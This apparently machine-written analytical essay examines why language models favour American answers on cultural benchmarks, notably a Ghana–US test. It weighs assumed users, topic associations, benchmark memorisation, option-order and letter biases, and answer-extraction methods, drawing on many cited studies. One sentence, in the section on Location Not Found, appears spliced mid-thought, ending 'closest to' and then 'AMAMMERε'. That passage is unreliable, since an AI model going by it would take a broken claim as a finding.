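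The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the models' preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the model examined most closely still preferred an English answer more often when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language as a variable to the statistical model improved its predictions, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

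These percentages may be too low. To measure perplexity fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judging model's own style. They acknowledge that errors in this step could make perplexity look less important than it is. The answers they tested also differed in language and correctness, while "a piggy bank" and "a susu box" are both good answers and both in English. The researchers also measured each answer's perplexity after its question, so their measure combines the answer prior with the answer's fit to the question.

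Even so, the result makes it unlikely that familiar wording accounts for most of a model's picks from a list. If an answer's probability after the question predicts those picks this weakly, its probability without the question would probably not predict them much better. Llama3-70B's even split without the question also supports this conclusion. Wording may well decide some items, but most of the US lead more likely comes from how the model connects the answers with the question.

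## What a culturally neutral question adds

Llama3-70B showed no lean towards either country until it saw a question, and the question named neither. At least four things could explain this:

- The model assumes that the user, or the scene, is American.
- In the text the model learned from, American answers are more strongly associated with the question's topic.
- The question uses American wording or takes American habits for granted.
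- The model recognises the question from an existing benchmark and remembers the original answer.

The first two causes would be cultural biases of the model. American wording would be a fault in the test, and a memorized answer would result from where the researchers found their questions. Several of these causes could affect the same item.

### An assumed American user

The best evidence for an American default comes from the models' internal workings. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,261 short scenarios based on an online guide to the customs of 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model must say what the host should do with it. The study tested three open-weight models on each scenario, both with and without the country's name.

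Just before it answers, a model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it has computed from the prompt. The researchers measured how far naming the country moved that state:

shift = ‖state with country − state without country‖ ÷ ‖state without country‖

The double bars mean the length of the list as a vector, so a shift of 0.4 means the state moved by 40% of its length. In all three models, naming the United States moved the state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The further a country's name moved the state, the more naming that country tended to improve the model's advice (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). One would expect both results if the models started out close to the US.

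The advice had a similar bias. When the models wrote freely and the question named no country, their advice matched documented customs 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers read 45 answers that conflicted with customs elsewhere, and nearly all gave specific advice suited to a punctual, informal office, such as calling a colleague by first name or treating a 15-minute delay as unprofessional.

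But the default was much weaker when the models chose between two listed options. When no country was named, the gap was 8 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen, and Gemma did slightly better on the other 70 countries. The Ghana–US study also used listed options, so the free-form results probably overstate how much a default could matter in that study.

Survey answers show a similar default. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 answered as "an average person", and then as an average person from each of six countries. When the prompt named no country, both models' answers were closest to the US. Telling GPT-5 to answer as an American barely changed its total distance from the US (from 87 to 83). The same instruction increased DeepSeek's distance from 52 to 98.

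The default isn't American in every model, though. *CulTrace* (2025) looked at which cultures models associate internally with a question and found that the most common wrong guess was Japan for a Llama model and the US for a Gemma model.

A model can also be biased towards US answers without assuming an American user. *Location Not Found* uses 44 questions that don't name a place, such as what the emergency phone number is, in 12 languages. Across 32 models, 50% of non-English responses included the US answer, compared with about 26% expected from overlap between countries' answers. However, only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one. Another 17.5% added the American answer to the local one, which a model can't do when it has to pick one option. The excess of US answers was just 7 percentage points for questions about leisure and culture, the topic closest to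 AMAMMERε.

The even split in the answer-only format is another problem for this explanation. A model that always assumed an American user should pick the piggy bank from a bare list too. A default user could explain the gap between the formats only if the model doesn't assume a place until the prompt describes a situation. The hidden-state results can't test this, because every prompt in that experiment described a situation. They also can't distinguish a model that assumes an American setting from one that learned about gifts and meetings mostly from American text.

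### Cultures that models infer but don't apply

If a model's cultural lean comes from assumptions about the user, its guess about where the user lives should affect its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested this with 4,992 conversations about images, covering users from ten countries. Most of the conversations end with a question about a measurement, such as the temperature on a thermometer. A French user should get the answer in Celsius, and an American user should get it in Fahrenheit.

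The conversations vary in how much they reveal about the user's country. Some have no clues, while others have one or two indirect ones, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. In the most explicit version, the user says "I am from France". The researchers asked models to name the user's country in one task and to answer the user's question in another.

With one indirect clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was nearly always right. Accuracy on units started at 30% to 60% without any clues, because a model can often guess a suitable unit from the image, but it rose much more slowly as clues were added. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, they did about as well on units as on countries, though smaller models still had a larger gap between the two. So the models often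 had the information they needed but didn't use it unless the prompt told them to.

The runs with no conversation are the closest to a culturally neutral question. When asked where the user was from, the models most often said they didn't know, but the country they named most often was the US. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named it 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which an American user wouldn't expect. Only prices followed American usage, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars.

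This is evidence that assuming the user is American is not the main cause. A model can guess that the user is American and still give an answer that suits most of the rest of the world. However, measurements are only a small part of culture, and a model might treat customs differently.

The results fit the second explanation somewhat better, because the choice of unit seems to depend on the topic. The researchers found "USD" 113 million times in a large collection of text, about twice as often as all the other currencies they tested combined. But raw frequency doesn't explain everything, because imperial units of speed also outnumbered metric ones, by about 70 to 30, in the same kind of search, and the researchers report no similar exception for speed.

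The gap between inferring a culture and applying it could also explain why Ghanaian markers worked only some of the time. A model may associate pesewas with Ghana and still answer "a piggy bank".

### Associations with the topic

If the words "kid" and "coins" make "a piggy bank" more likely by association, the effect should disappear when the model sees only a list of answers, which contains neither word. Association therefore predicts a difference between the formats without extra assumptions about the user or anything else, which is an advantage over the default-user explanation.

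There is little direct evidence, because nobody appears to have counted how often the AMAMMERε answers occur near their topics in training data. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who could search OLMo-7B's training data. The model generated more foods and clothes that it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture was common in the data, and it generated none for some rare cultures. But their prompts always named a culture, so the result shows what models lack for rare cultures, not what they generate when no culture is given.

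In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, models did best on names and objects that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a web collection, so more text about an answer doesn't always help. For a cultural test, the useful count is probably how often an answer occurs with the topic. For a model with public training data, a researcher could count how often each AMAMMERε answer occurs near the key words of its question and check whether the US lead is largest where the American answer has the biggest advantage in these counts.

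### A neutral question with answers from twelve cultures

DiSCo-Bench, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, gives the most detailed recent evidence on how models answer neutral questions. The researchers started with 393 questions from BLEnD and had a language model remove the country from each. They dropped 89 for which they couldn't assemble four genuine answers, which left 304.

One question asks what people usually have for breakfast. The options are eggs (from the US), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the UK), but the models don't see which answer came from where. Six models answered every question at four levels of context:

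| Level | What the prompt adds to the question and options |
|---|---|
| C0 | nothing |
| C1 | the user's location |
| C2 | the user's location and a request for a locally appropriate choice |
| C3 | one cultural fact about each option, but no location |

The researchers presented each set of options in four orders. At C3 they also rotated the order of the facts, because all six models tended to favour the option whose fact came first.

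Some cultures supplied more options than others, with between 65 and 136 each. To correct for this, the researchers divided each culture's picks by its appearances and then rescaled the results to add up to 1:

selection rate of culture *c* = [picks(*c*) ÷ appearances(*c*)] ÷ Σ [picks(*c′*) ÷ appearances(*c′*)]

The sum covers all 12 cultures, so a model with no lean would give each of them 1/12, or 0.083. These are the averages for the six models:

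| Culture | No context (C0) | A fact for each option (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| US | 0.170 | 0.185 |
| China | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| South Korea | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| Spain | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| Indonesia | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Greece | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| West Java | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Algeria | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Assam | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| Ethiopia | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Northern Nigeria | 0.030 | 0.033 |

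Multiplying each culture's selection rate by three gives a rough estimate of how often its option was chosen when it appeared. By this estimate, the UK option was chosen about 55% of the time and the Northern Nigerian one about 9%. With four options per question, the average is about 25%.

The models see the question even at C0, so "no context" doesn't measure answer-only preference. Running the same 304 lists without their questions would be an easy way to find out whether newer models also split evenly.

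Adding the user's location helped, as this table shows. The first two columns of figures list how often models picked the option from the user's location. The gap is the average for the UK, the US, South Korea and China minus the average for Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam.

| Model | Location (C1) | Location and request (C2) | Reported gap at C0 | Reported gap at C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% | 66% | 0.122 | 0.176 |
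| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 66% | 0.122 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 64% | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43% | 50% | 0.097 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49% | 58% | 0.111 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 47% | 56% | 0.104 | 0.189 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the cues widened the gap. The reported gap did rise in all six models, but the C0 and C2 figures seem to be on different scales. The C0 gap compares selection rates, which must add to 1 across the 12 cultures. The C2 gaps are too large to be differences between such rates, given how often models complied for the other cultures. They look like differences between compliance rates, each of which could reach 100%. On that scale, the C0 gap would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and the location cue would have narrowed it.

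The cues seem to have worked least well for the cultures that most needed them. At C2, models picked the local option 41% of the time for Northern Nigeria, 49% for Ethiopia and 55% for Assam, compared with about 60% across all 12 cultures.

The cultural facts given at C3 changed the models' answers very little. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the C0 and C3 distributions, which is zero when two distributions are identical, stayed below 0.02 for every model. This makes ignorance a less likely cause of the lean. If models had avoided soy milk only because they didn't know that people in China drink it at breakfast, telling them so should have made them choose it more often.

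The same result does not fit well with the idea that the models assume an American user. The facts identified the American option, so a model that assumed an American user should have picked it easily, but the US rate rose only from 0.170 to 0.185. The UK rate was also slightly higher than the US rate at C0, which suggests a bias towards English-speaking countries in general.

Arora and colleagues attribute the lean to unbalanced training data, but they didn't test that. The answer options may also contribute. People eat eggs and toast in many countries, and porridge is a traditional British breakfast even though it counts as West Javanese here. A model that picks eggs may just be naming a common breakfast. AMAMMERε is better protected because volunteers from both countries confirmed that they preferred different answers.

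### Why the favoured culture changes with the items

Models don't always favour the US or the UK. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible pieces of advice. Each piece reflects the values of one group of countries, such as Nordic Europe, Southern Asia or the English-speaking "Anglo" group. The researchers balanced the order of the options and didn't label them.

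With ten options, an even split would give each group 10%. The models chose the Nordic advice 20.2% of the time, and it was the most common choice for all 17 models and in all seven areas of life the dilemmas covered. Germanic Europe got 12.4%, Sub-Saharan Africa 11.5% and the Anglo group 11.3%. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8%, and Eastern Europe 5.6%.

If models generally defaulted to an American user, the Anglo advice in CCD-Bench should have done much better. The Sub-Saharan African advice finished slightly ahead of it, whereas Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria came last in DiSCo-Bench. DiSCo-Bench questions are about what people usually do, while CCD-Bench questions are about what someone should do. A model might predict that an American manager would give blunt feedback and still recommend talking things over.

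The way Rahman and Salam made the options probably also affects the results. OpenAI's o3 model wrote them from descriptions of each group's values, and human reviewers then checked that they were reasonable. A "Nordic" option is therefore o3's idea of Nordic advice, which emphasises equality and consensus, and chatbots may favour such advice whatever culture it comes from. So a preference for one culture's answers on a particular set of items, including the US lead on AMAMMERε, is weak evidence of a general preference for that culture.

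### American assumptions in a neutral question

Acquaye and colleagues removed "any obvious cultural markers" from their unspecified questions, but less obvious ones could remain. In the coin item, "my kid" will put coins somewhere "in their room", which implies that the child has a room and keeps money there. A piggy bank fits that situation well, but a different answer might fit a household where children share a room.

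The pronoun may also be a cue. The unspecified coin question uses "their", which matches the gender-neutral wording of the US versions rather than the "he" or "she" of the Ghanaian ones. One item can't show how common this is, but anyone could count the cases in the public dataset.

English itself could also act as a cue. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined answers about laws and institutions when the prompt named no country. The language of the question consistently predicted which country's institutions a chatbot described, although English was less closely tied to a single country. One explanation the researchers suggest is that English terms such as "labor union" often occur in text about US institutions. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models asked for English, with no variety specified, mostly write American English, and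 that they sometimes do so even when asked for British English.

Neither study tested whether American wording in a question changes which answer a model picks. The Ghana–US results are compatible with such an effect, since adding a US marker to the neutral questions raised Llama3-70B's US share only slightly. The increase would be small if the neutral questions already seemed fairly American, but also if the model assumed an American user by default or associated the topic with the US.

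A fairer test would include neutral questions that began in Ghana rather than in existing benchmarks. Ghanaian volunteers could write questions about their daily lives, and the researchers could then remove the markers in the same way. If the US lead were much smaller on those questions, hidden assumptions would be a likely reason. The researchers could also show people from both countries the existing neutral questions and ask where they thought each one came from.

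### Memory of the original benchmarks

The questions taken from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA had official answers that the first author expected Ghanaians to reject. Many of those answers probably resemble the American answers in AMAMMERε. A model that had memorised a question and its official answer would then appear to favour the US. In the answer-only format, the model would be given only new answers, with no memorised text to match, which could also explain the even split in that format.

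The researchers trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on all three of these benchmarks, but the paper doesn't say whether they left out the questions chosen for AMAMMERε. Adding the question raised the US share less in these two models than in any of the others. If remembered answers were the main cause of the increase, these two models should have been among the most affected.

This evidence is limited because both models are small and didn't learn the benchmarks very well, scoring between 60% and 70% on the held-out parts. Training on the official answers may also have made RoBERTa favour American-style answers in general, which would fit its US lead when it saw no question.

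Acquaye and colleagues didn't test whether the benchmarks were in the six large models' training data. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives some indirect evidence for the Llama 3 family. It classes 30% of CommonsenseQA and 63% of Social IQa as contaminated, because similar text occurs in the training data, and also gives a high figure for PIQA. But it estimates that contamination raised scores by less than 1 point on CommonsenseQA and by between 2 and 3 points on Social IQa. Llama3-70B's US share rose by 25 points when the question was included. To explain that rise, memorization would need to have a much larger effect on the Ghana–US items than it seems to have on the original tests.

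Less is known about Llama 2. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), its developers published contamination results only for HellaSwag and MMLU, neither of which supplied questions for AMAMMERε.

DiSCo-Bench provides another reason to doubt that memory is the main cause. BLEnD has separate answers for each country, so removing the country from a question leaves no single official answer that would favour the US or the UK. The models still leaned towards both countries.

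Researchers could check this explanation with public data by matching each AMAMMERε question to its source and sorting the questions by whether the official answer resembles the American one. If models are recalling remembered answers, the US lead should be much larger where the two answers are similar. However, those questions may also have the most familiar American answers, so the researchers should reword the questions heavily and run them again. Rewording should make a remembered answer harder to recall but leave an association with the topic mostly intact.

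## The view that forced choice does not reveal a stable preference

The explanations so far all assume that a model's picks are evidence of something it has learned, such as an association between coins and piggy banks. A sceptic could reply that the model makes many of these picks only because the test requires an answer. A person with no preference between piggy banks and susu boxes can still circle one if the form requires it, and the tester will record a preference.

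Both formats force a model to pick an answer, even when it has no stable preference. Comparing the formats would cancel out this weakness only if models lacked a clear preference equally often in both, and their picks in those cases followed the same pattern. That is unlikely, because a model has much less basis for choosing one good answer over another without the question. Forced choice could therefore produce part of the gap between their results.

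But the gap alone isn't evidence for the sceptical view. A stable preference should survive changes that don't matter, like reversing the order of the answers, but removing the question does matter. More useful evidence comes from experiments that changed only how the test presented its questions or collected answers.

### A ranking that disappeared

One such experiment concerns how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or in another. They concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The model had no way to answer that it valued them equally.

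Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the same 11 countries on two scales. On the 4-point scale, GPT-4o had to favour one country at least slightly. The 5-point scale added "no preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair of countries in both directions, three times each, which makes 330 answers per scale. They then converted each rating to a score between 0 and 1:

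score = (rating − lowest possible rating) ÷ (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

A single answer on the 4-point scale can score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but not 0.5. The countries' average scores differed on that scale, which produced a ranking. On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50 and the ranking disappeared.

Khan and colleagues may go a little too far in concluding that answers like these are largely products of the format. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and settled each case at random, the 4-point scores should have been roughly equal too. Something systematic probably determined the answers, and it could matter whenever a task requires a single choice. Developers may also have trained the model to treat all lives as equal, in which case choosing the midpoint could be a learned response to a sensitive topic. A question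 about coins is not sensitive in this way, so the model might choose a neutral option less often.

Adding a neutral option to a cultural test could raise the American share of a model's non-neutral picks while removing most of its apparent preference for American answers. In an invented example, a model prefers the American answer on 20 items out of 100 and has no preference on the other 80. When it has to choose, it picks the American answer on 60 of those 80, perhaps because the wording is more familiar, and the Ghanaian answer on the other 20. The tester records 80 American picks and 20 Ghanaian ones. With a neutral option, the same model gives 20 American picks, no Ghanaian picks and 80 neutral ones. The American share has risen from 80% to 100%, so the tester would need to report the neutral picks as well.

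Neither format in the Ghana–US study had a neutral option, nor did the shorter lists of answers. Researchers could add "both would suit equally well" to both formats to see how much of each result depends on forcing a choice. If Llama3-70B's even split in the answer-only format reflects indifference, it should often choose the neutral option there. It should also keep most of its American picks in the question-and-answer format if those reflect a real preference.

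### Three assumptions about cultural preference

The experiment on human lives was part of a larger study by Khan and colleagues. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models to test three assumptions that researchers often make when they give cultural surveys to models.

A model's answers are *stable* if they stay much the same when the tester changes only the presentation. The researchers took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' scores by more than the standard deviation between the countries' own answers, which was 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a trivial change could have a larger effect than a typical difference between countries.

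They also tested preferences that the models didn't state directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated them as job applications. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly shifted the ratings on five dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted them on three, as did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. The effect of role is weaker evidence of instability, because a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

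*Extrapolability* means that similarity to a culture on a few issues predicts similarity on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and then on fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping barely better than chance. This was true of people's survey answers as well as models' answers, so the poor match is partly due to culture itself. A model that favours American answers about household objects may not favour American views on religion or work.

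*Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. The models did badly at this. With one published prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An optimised prompt with worked examples reduced this ratio to 1.94.

The Ghana–US results look better on this last point, because Llama3-70B changed many of its picks when the cultural marker changed. If those picks were only a by-product of forced choice, they wouldn't change with the question. The sceptical view is therefore much more plausible for questions with no marker, and especially for lists with no question.

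### Letters and positions

When nothing else decides between two answers, a model may produce "A" more readily than "D", whatever text follows the letter, or it may favour whichever answer comes first. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zheng and colleagues (2024) separated these two causes. Moving the letters to different positions made little difference to how unevenly models chose, but removing the letters made their choices much more even, so the letters were the main cause.

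The effect can be large and differs between models. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 picked C most often, at 32.3%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for "A" across 43 models that answered survey questions. After they adjusted for order and labels, the answers tended towards uniformly random. This strongly supports the sceptical view, because very little preference seemed to remain.

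A fixed answer order can make a habit of picking "A" look like a cultural preference. For example, a test might have 100 items with two answers each, with the American answer first on 60. Without the question, a model picks "A" on 80% of items regardless of content and compares the answers on the other 20%. With the question, it picks "A" automatically on only 10%. The table gives the share of American answers the model would choose, assuming that it picks "A" automatically just as often whichever answer comes first.

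| What the model does when it compares the answers | American answer first on 60 items | Each item shown in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| No question: picks each country equally often | 58% | 50% |
| No question: always picks the Ghanaian answer | 48% | 40% |
| With the question: picks each country equally often | 51% | 50% |

In the first row, a model with no cultural preference appears to favour the US by 58 to 42. Including the question nearly removes this false preference, so the two formats differ by 7 points for reasons unrelated to culture. The second row is more relevant to the Ghana–US study. This model always chooses the Ghanaian answer when it compares the two answers, yet its result looks like an even split.

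The usual remedy is to rotate the options. With four answers, the tester shows each item four times, moving the first answer to the end after each showing. In the coin item, the piggy bank would be A, then D, then C, then B. Each answer appears once under each letter, so a fixed preference for one letter favours no country. Arora and colleagues did this in their 12-culture benchmark. Testing all 24 orders would be more thorough, but would mean showing each item six times as often.

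Repeating the same order works less well than varying it. According to Didenko and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal cost when they used models as judges. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 62.5% of the time when they varied the order and 60.9% when they only repeated it. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the order bias either.

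But rotation can't recover a preference that the model rarely uses. In the second row of the table, rotation lowers the US share from 48% to 40%, although the model picked no American answers when it compared the content. The tester should also count how often the pick changes when the answers swap places. In this example, the pick would change on 80% of items without the question and 10% with it, which would show that the even split came mostly from the model choosing by letter.

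Acquaye and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the options, so a model's preference for certain letters could have affected their results in both formats. Suppose every American answer was under A, and a model chose letters as unevenly as LLaMA-30B did. Letter preference alone would give it a US share of 56% if every Ghanaian answer was under B, 61% under C and 69% under D. These figures are rough, because letter preference may be stronger when no answer is clearly right. An unlucky order could still explain a fair part of the smaller US leads, but it is unlikely to explain Llama3-70B's 74.5%.

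The answer-only result is more vulnerable to this objection. The earlier estimate from the distractor rate, that at most a third of Llama3-70B's picks were fallbacks, assumed that fallback picks were spread evenly across the four kinds of answer. If the distractors rarely appeared under the letter the model defaults to, many more of its picks could have been fallbacks.

### What models write without a list

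Researchers can avoid option letters by letting models write their own answers. If forced choice creates cultural preferences, those preferences should shrink when models answer without a list of options.

The evidence on this is mixed. Didenko and colleagues report that *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir and colleagues, found stronger cultural effects without closed choices. Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. But CDEval, a test of cultural values, included a check of six free responses from GPT-4, and five favoured neither side. Arif and colleagues found a much larger lean towards English-speaking countries in written advice than in picks from two options, which suggests that fixed options can hide a lean as well as create one.

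Open questions can also point to a different culture than forced-choice questions do. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, gave eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. In a typical question, they asked what values shape family life in an unnamed place, and in the prompt they told the model to choose the place. They then used another model to identify the countries in each answer.

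The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official, which made up 43% to 78% of their choices, depending on the model. Among the remaining countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the US most often, and one chose both equally often. In 10,560 answers in English, the eight models named Japan 2,893 times and the US 2,028 times, even though English is the main language of the US.

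This is hard to reconcile with a general American default, and it complicates the idea that models simply favour the cultures they have read most about. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight other models before and after instruction tuning, using 1,320 English questions. Mentions of Japan rose from an average of 148 to 341, while mentions of the US rose only from 299 to 343. The models without instruction tuning needed a different prompt with examples, which may explain some of the change. In a separate comparison of OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the largest shift came at the first stage of instruction tuning.

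The Japan result doesn't show that a model answering the coin question freely would give a Japanese answer. The prompt still forced a choice, because the model had to name a place. A model asked for an example of a culture may pick one that seems distinctive, but a parent asking where to put coins isn't asking for an example. The researchers also didn't run the same questions with a list of answers, so the contrast with the lean toward the UK and US in the 12-culture benchmark could come from the questions rather than the format.

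In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same 360 questions about men and women in three formats: a list of options, a scale of agreement and free text. The models were Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama (8 billion) and Gemma (12 billion). The study concerns gender, not culture. One question described a girl who found her maths class too easy and a boy who was afraid of failing, and asked who was bad at maths.

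Mistral was the most biased model overall when it chose from a list and the least biased when it wrote freely, so a tester who used only one format would have been wrong about how the models compare in the other. The list formats covered all six orders of the three options, so a single order can't explain the reversal. Order did matter, though, and sometimes changed the apparent direction of a bias.

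The list always included "undetermined", so the models could decline to choose, yet they still showed substantial bias. A neutral option therefore doesn't always remove a preference, although it did for GPT-4o. Bias in free text was low, but some may have been missed because Merzlyakova and colleagues used another model to sort the written answers, and it put refusals, vague replies and off-topic answers in the same category as "unknown".

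On the agreement scale, average bias was close to zero for questions where the text didn't settle the answer. But the models often agreed strongly with stereotypes on some questions and rejected them on others, and the two cancelled out. The same thing could be happening in the answer-only format, where the answers split evenly between Ghanaian and American. To find out, a tester would need to rotate the options and check whether the models still favoured the same answer on each item.

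### Stable rankings and shifting scores

The best reply to the sceptics is that some results survive changes to the test. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. One set of scenarios tested whether models favoured obedience or personal freedom, and the other tested whether they favoured religious or secular values. A model's score was the share of its choices that were freer or more secular. The scenarios covered seven topics and put the model in four roles, such as giving advice, acting for a user or judging someone else's behaviour.

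Average scores varied widely by role, from 0.573 when models acted for a user to 0.797 when they judged someone else, a difference of 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between topics was 0.207. But the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both measures in all four roles. Eleven models also answered in Russian, and their ranking closely matched the English one, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Five models answered again with written reasoning and gave the same answer 90% to 97% of the time.

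"Largely held" is generous for some of the comparisons. The average correlation between the rankings in two roles was 0.65 for obedience and freedom, but only 0.35 for religious and secular values. Each role had its own scenarios, so these correlations would have been only about 0.80 and 0.56 even if the models' values were perfectly stable. Models in the middle of the table changed rank a lot between roles. For example, T-Lite, a Russian model, was 19th in one role and 4th in another.

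Even a stable ranking wouldn't show how strong one model's preference is or which way it goes. Suppose three models have US shares of 60%, 70% and 75%, and a change of format lowers each by 25 points. The order stays the same, but the first two models now favour Ghana and the third is even. Something similar happened to Sonar Pro. It stayed in the bottom quarter of the freedom ranking in every role, but across both measures it picked the second option, usually the freer or more secular one, 35% of the time when acting for a user and 68% when judging someone else.

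In the Ghana–US study, the six large models rank in almost the same order by US share in both formats, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Llama3-70B is at the top and Llama2-7B at the bottom each time. But none of the six has a clear lean without the question, and five have one with it. The similar rankings are weak evidence, since the answer-only shares differ by less than 5 points and chance could easily reorder them. The correlation also falls to about 0.1 when the two small BERT-type models are included.

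A ranking can also be stable because of the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues kept that order fixed in their main runs, and the freer or more secular answer came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and keep its rank. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its records don't include the number of items or the size of the effects.

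Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found almost the opposite pattern, in which the shared lean was clearer than the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

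The noise was larger than the typical difference between models in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about the distance between some countries. But all ten models that gave enough answers to appear on the map were in the half that emphasises self-expression, which fits earlier findings of a Western lean.

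These two findings are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with their distance from an even split. If three models had US shares of 68%, 70% and 72%, and the noise was 5 points, the ratio would be 2.5. A tester couldn't tell which model favoured the US most, but could be fairly confident that all three favoured it. The same reasoning supports the shared US lead in the question-and-answer format.

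### Reading the answer from a model

The method of extracting an answer can also change the result. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh et al., 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey: the probability of the answer's letter, the perplexity of the letter and answer text together, and a count of answers in generated text. Results from all three changed noticeably when the researchers changed the prompt, the order of the options or their labels. Results based on perplexity varied least. Larger models varied less under every method, which is some reason to expect smaller effects in current models.

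Small technical choices had large effects. Some models put a space before the answer letter, which makes it a different token, and scoring the wrong version could change more than half of a model's answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a similar problem with sampling. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its average squared distance from American survey answers was 0.188 if it always chose the most likely next token, and 0.022 if it sampled at random from likely ones. The distance between Germany and Iran was 0.069, so the same model could seem close to American opinion or far from it.

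Using the most stable method wouldn't by itself reveal a preference. Shen and colleagues point out that a method giving every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but give the tester no information. An even split in every answer-only run would be just as uninformative if the model was only guessing.

Shen and colleagues therefore tested whether the values models expressed in a survey predicted their answers to other questions. They wrote scenarios in which people with different values would act differently, such as a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in, and asked models to rate the possible actions. The ratings usually correlated only weakly with the survey values, at about 0.1 to 0.3. A model's choice from a list may be a similarly poor guide to what it would suggest to a parent in Accra who asked where a child should keep coins.
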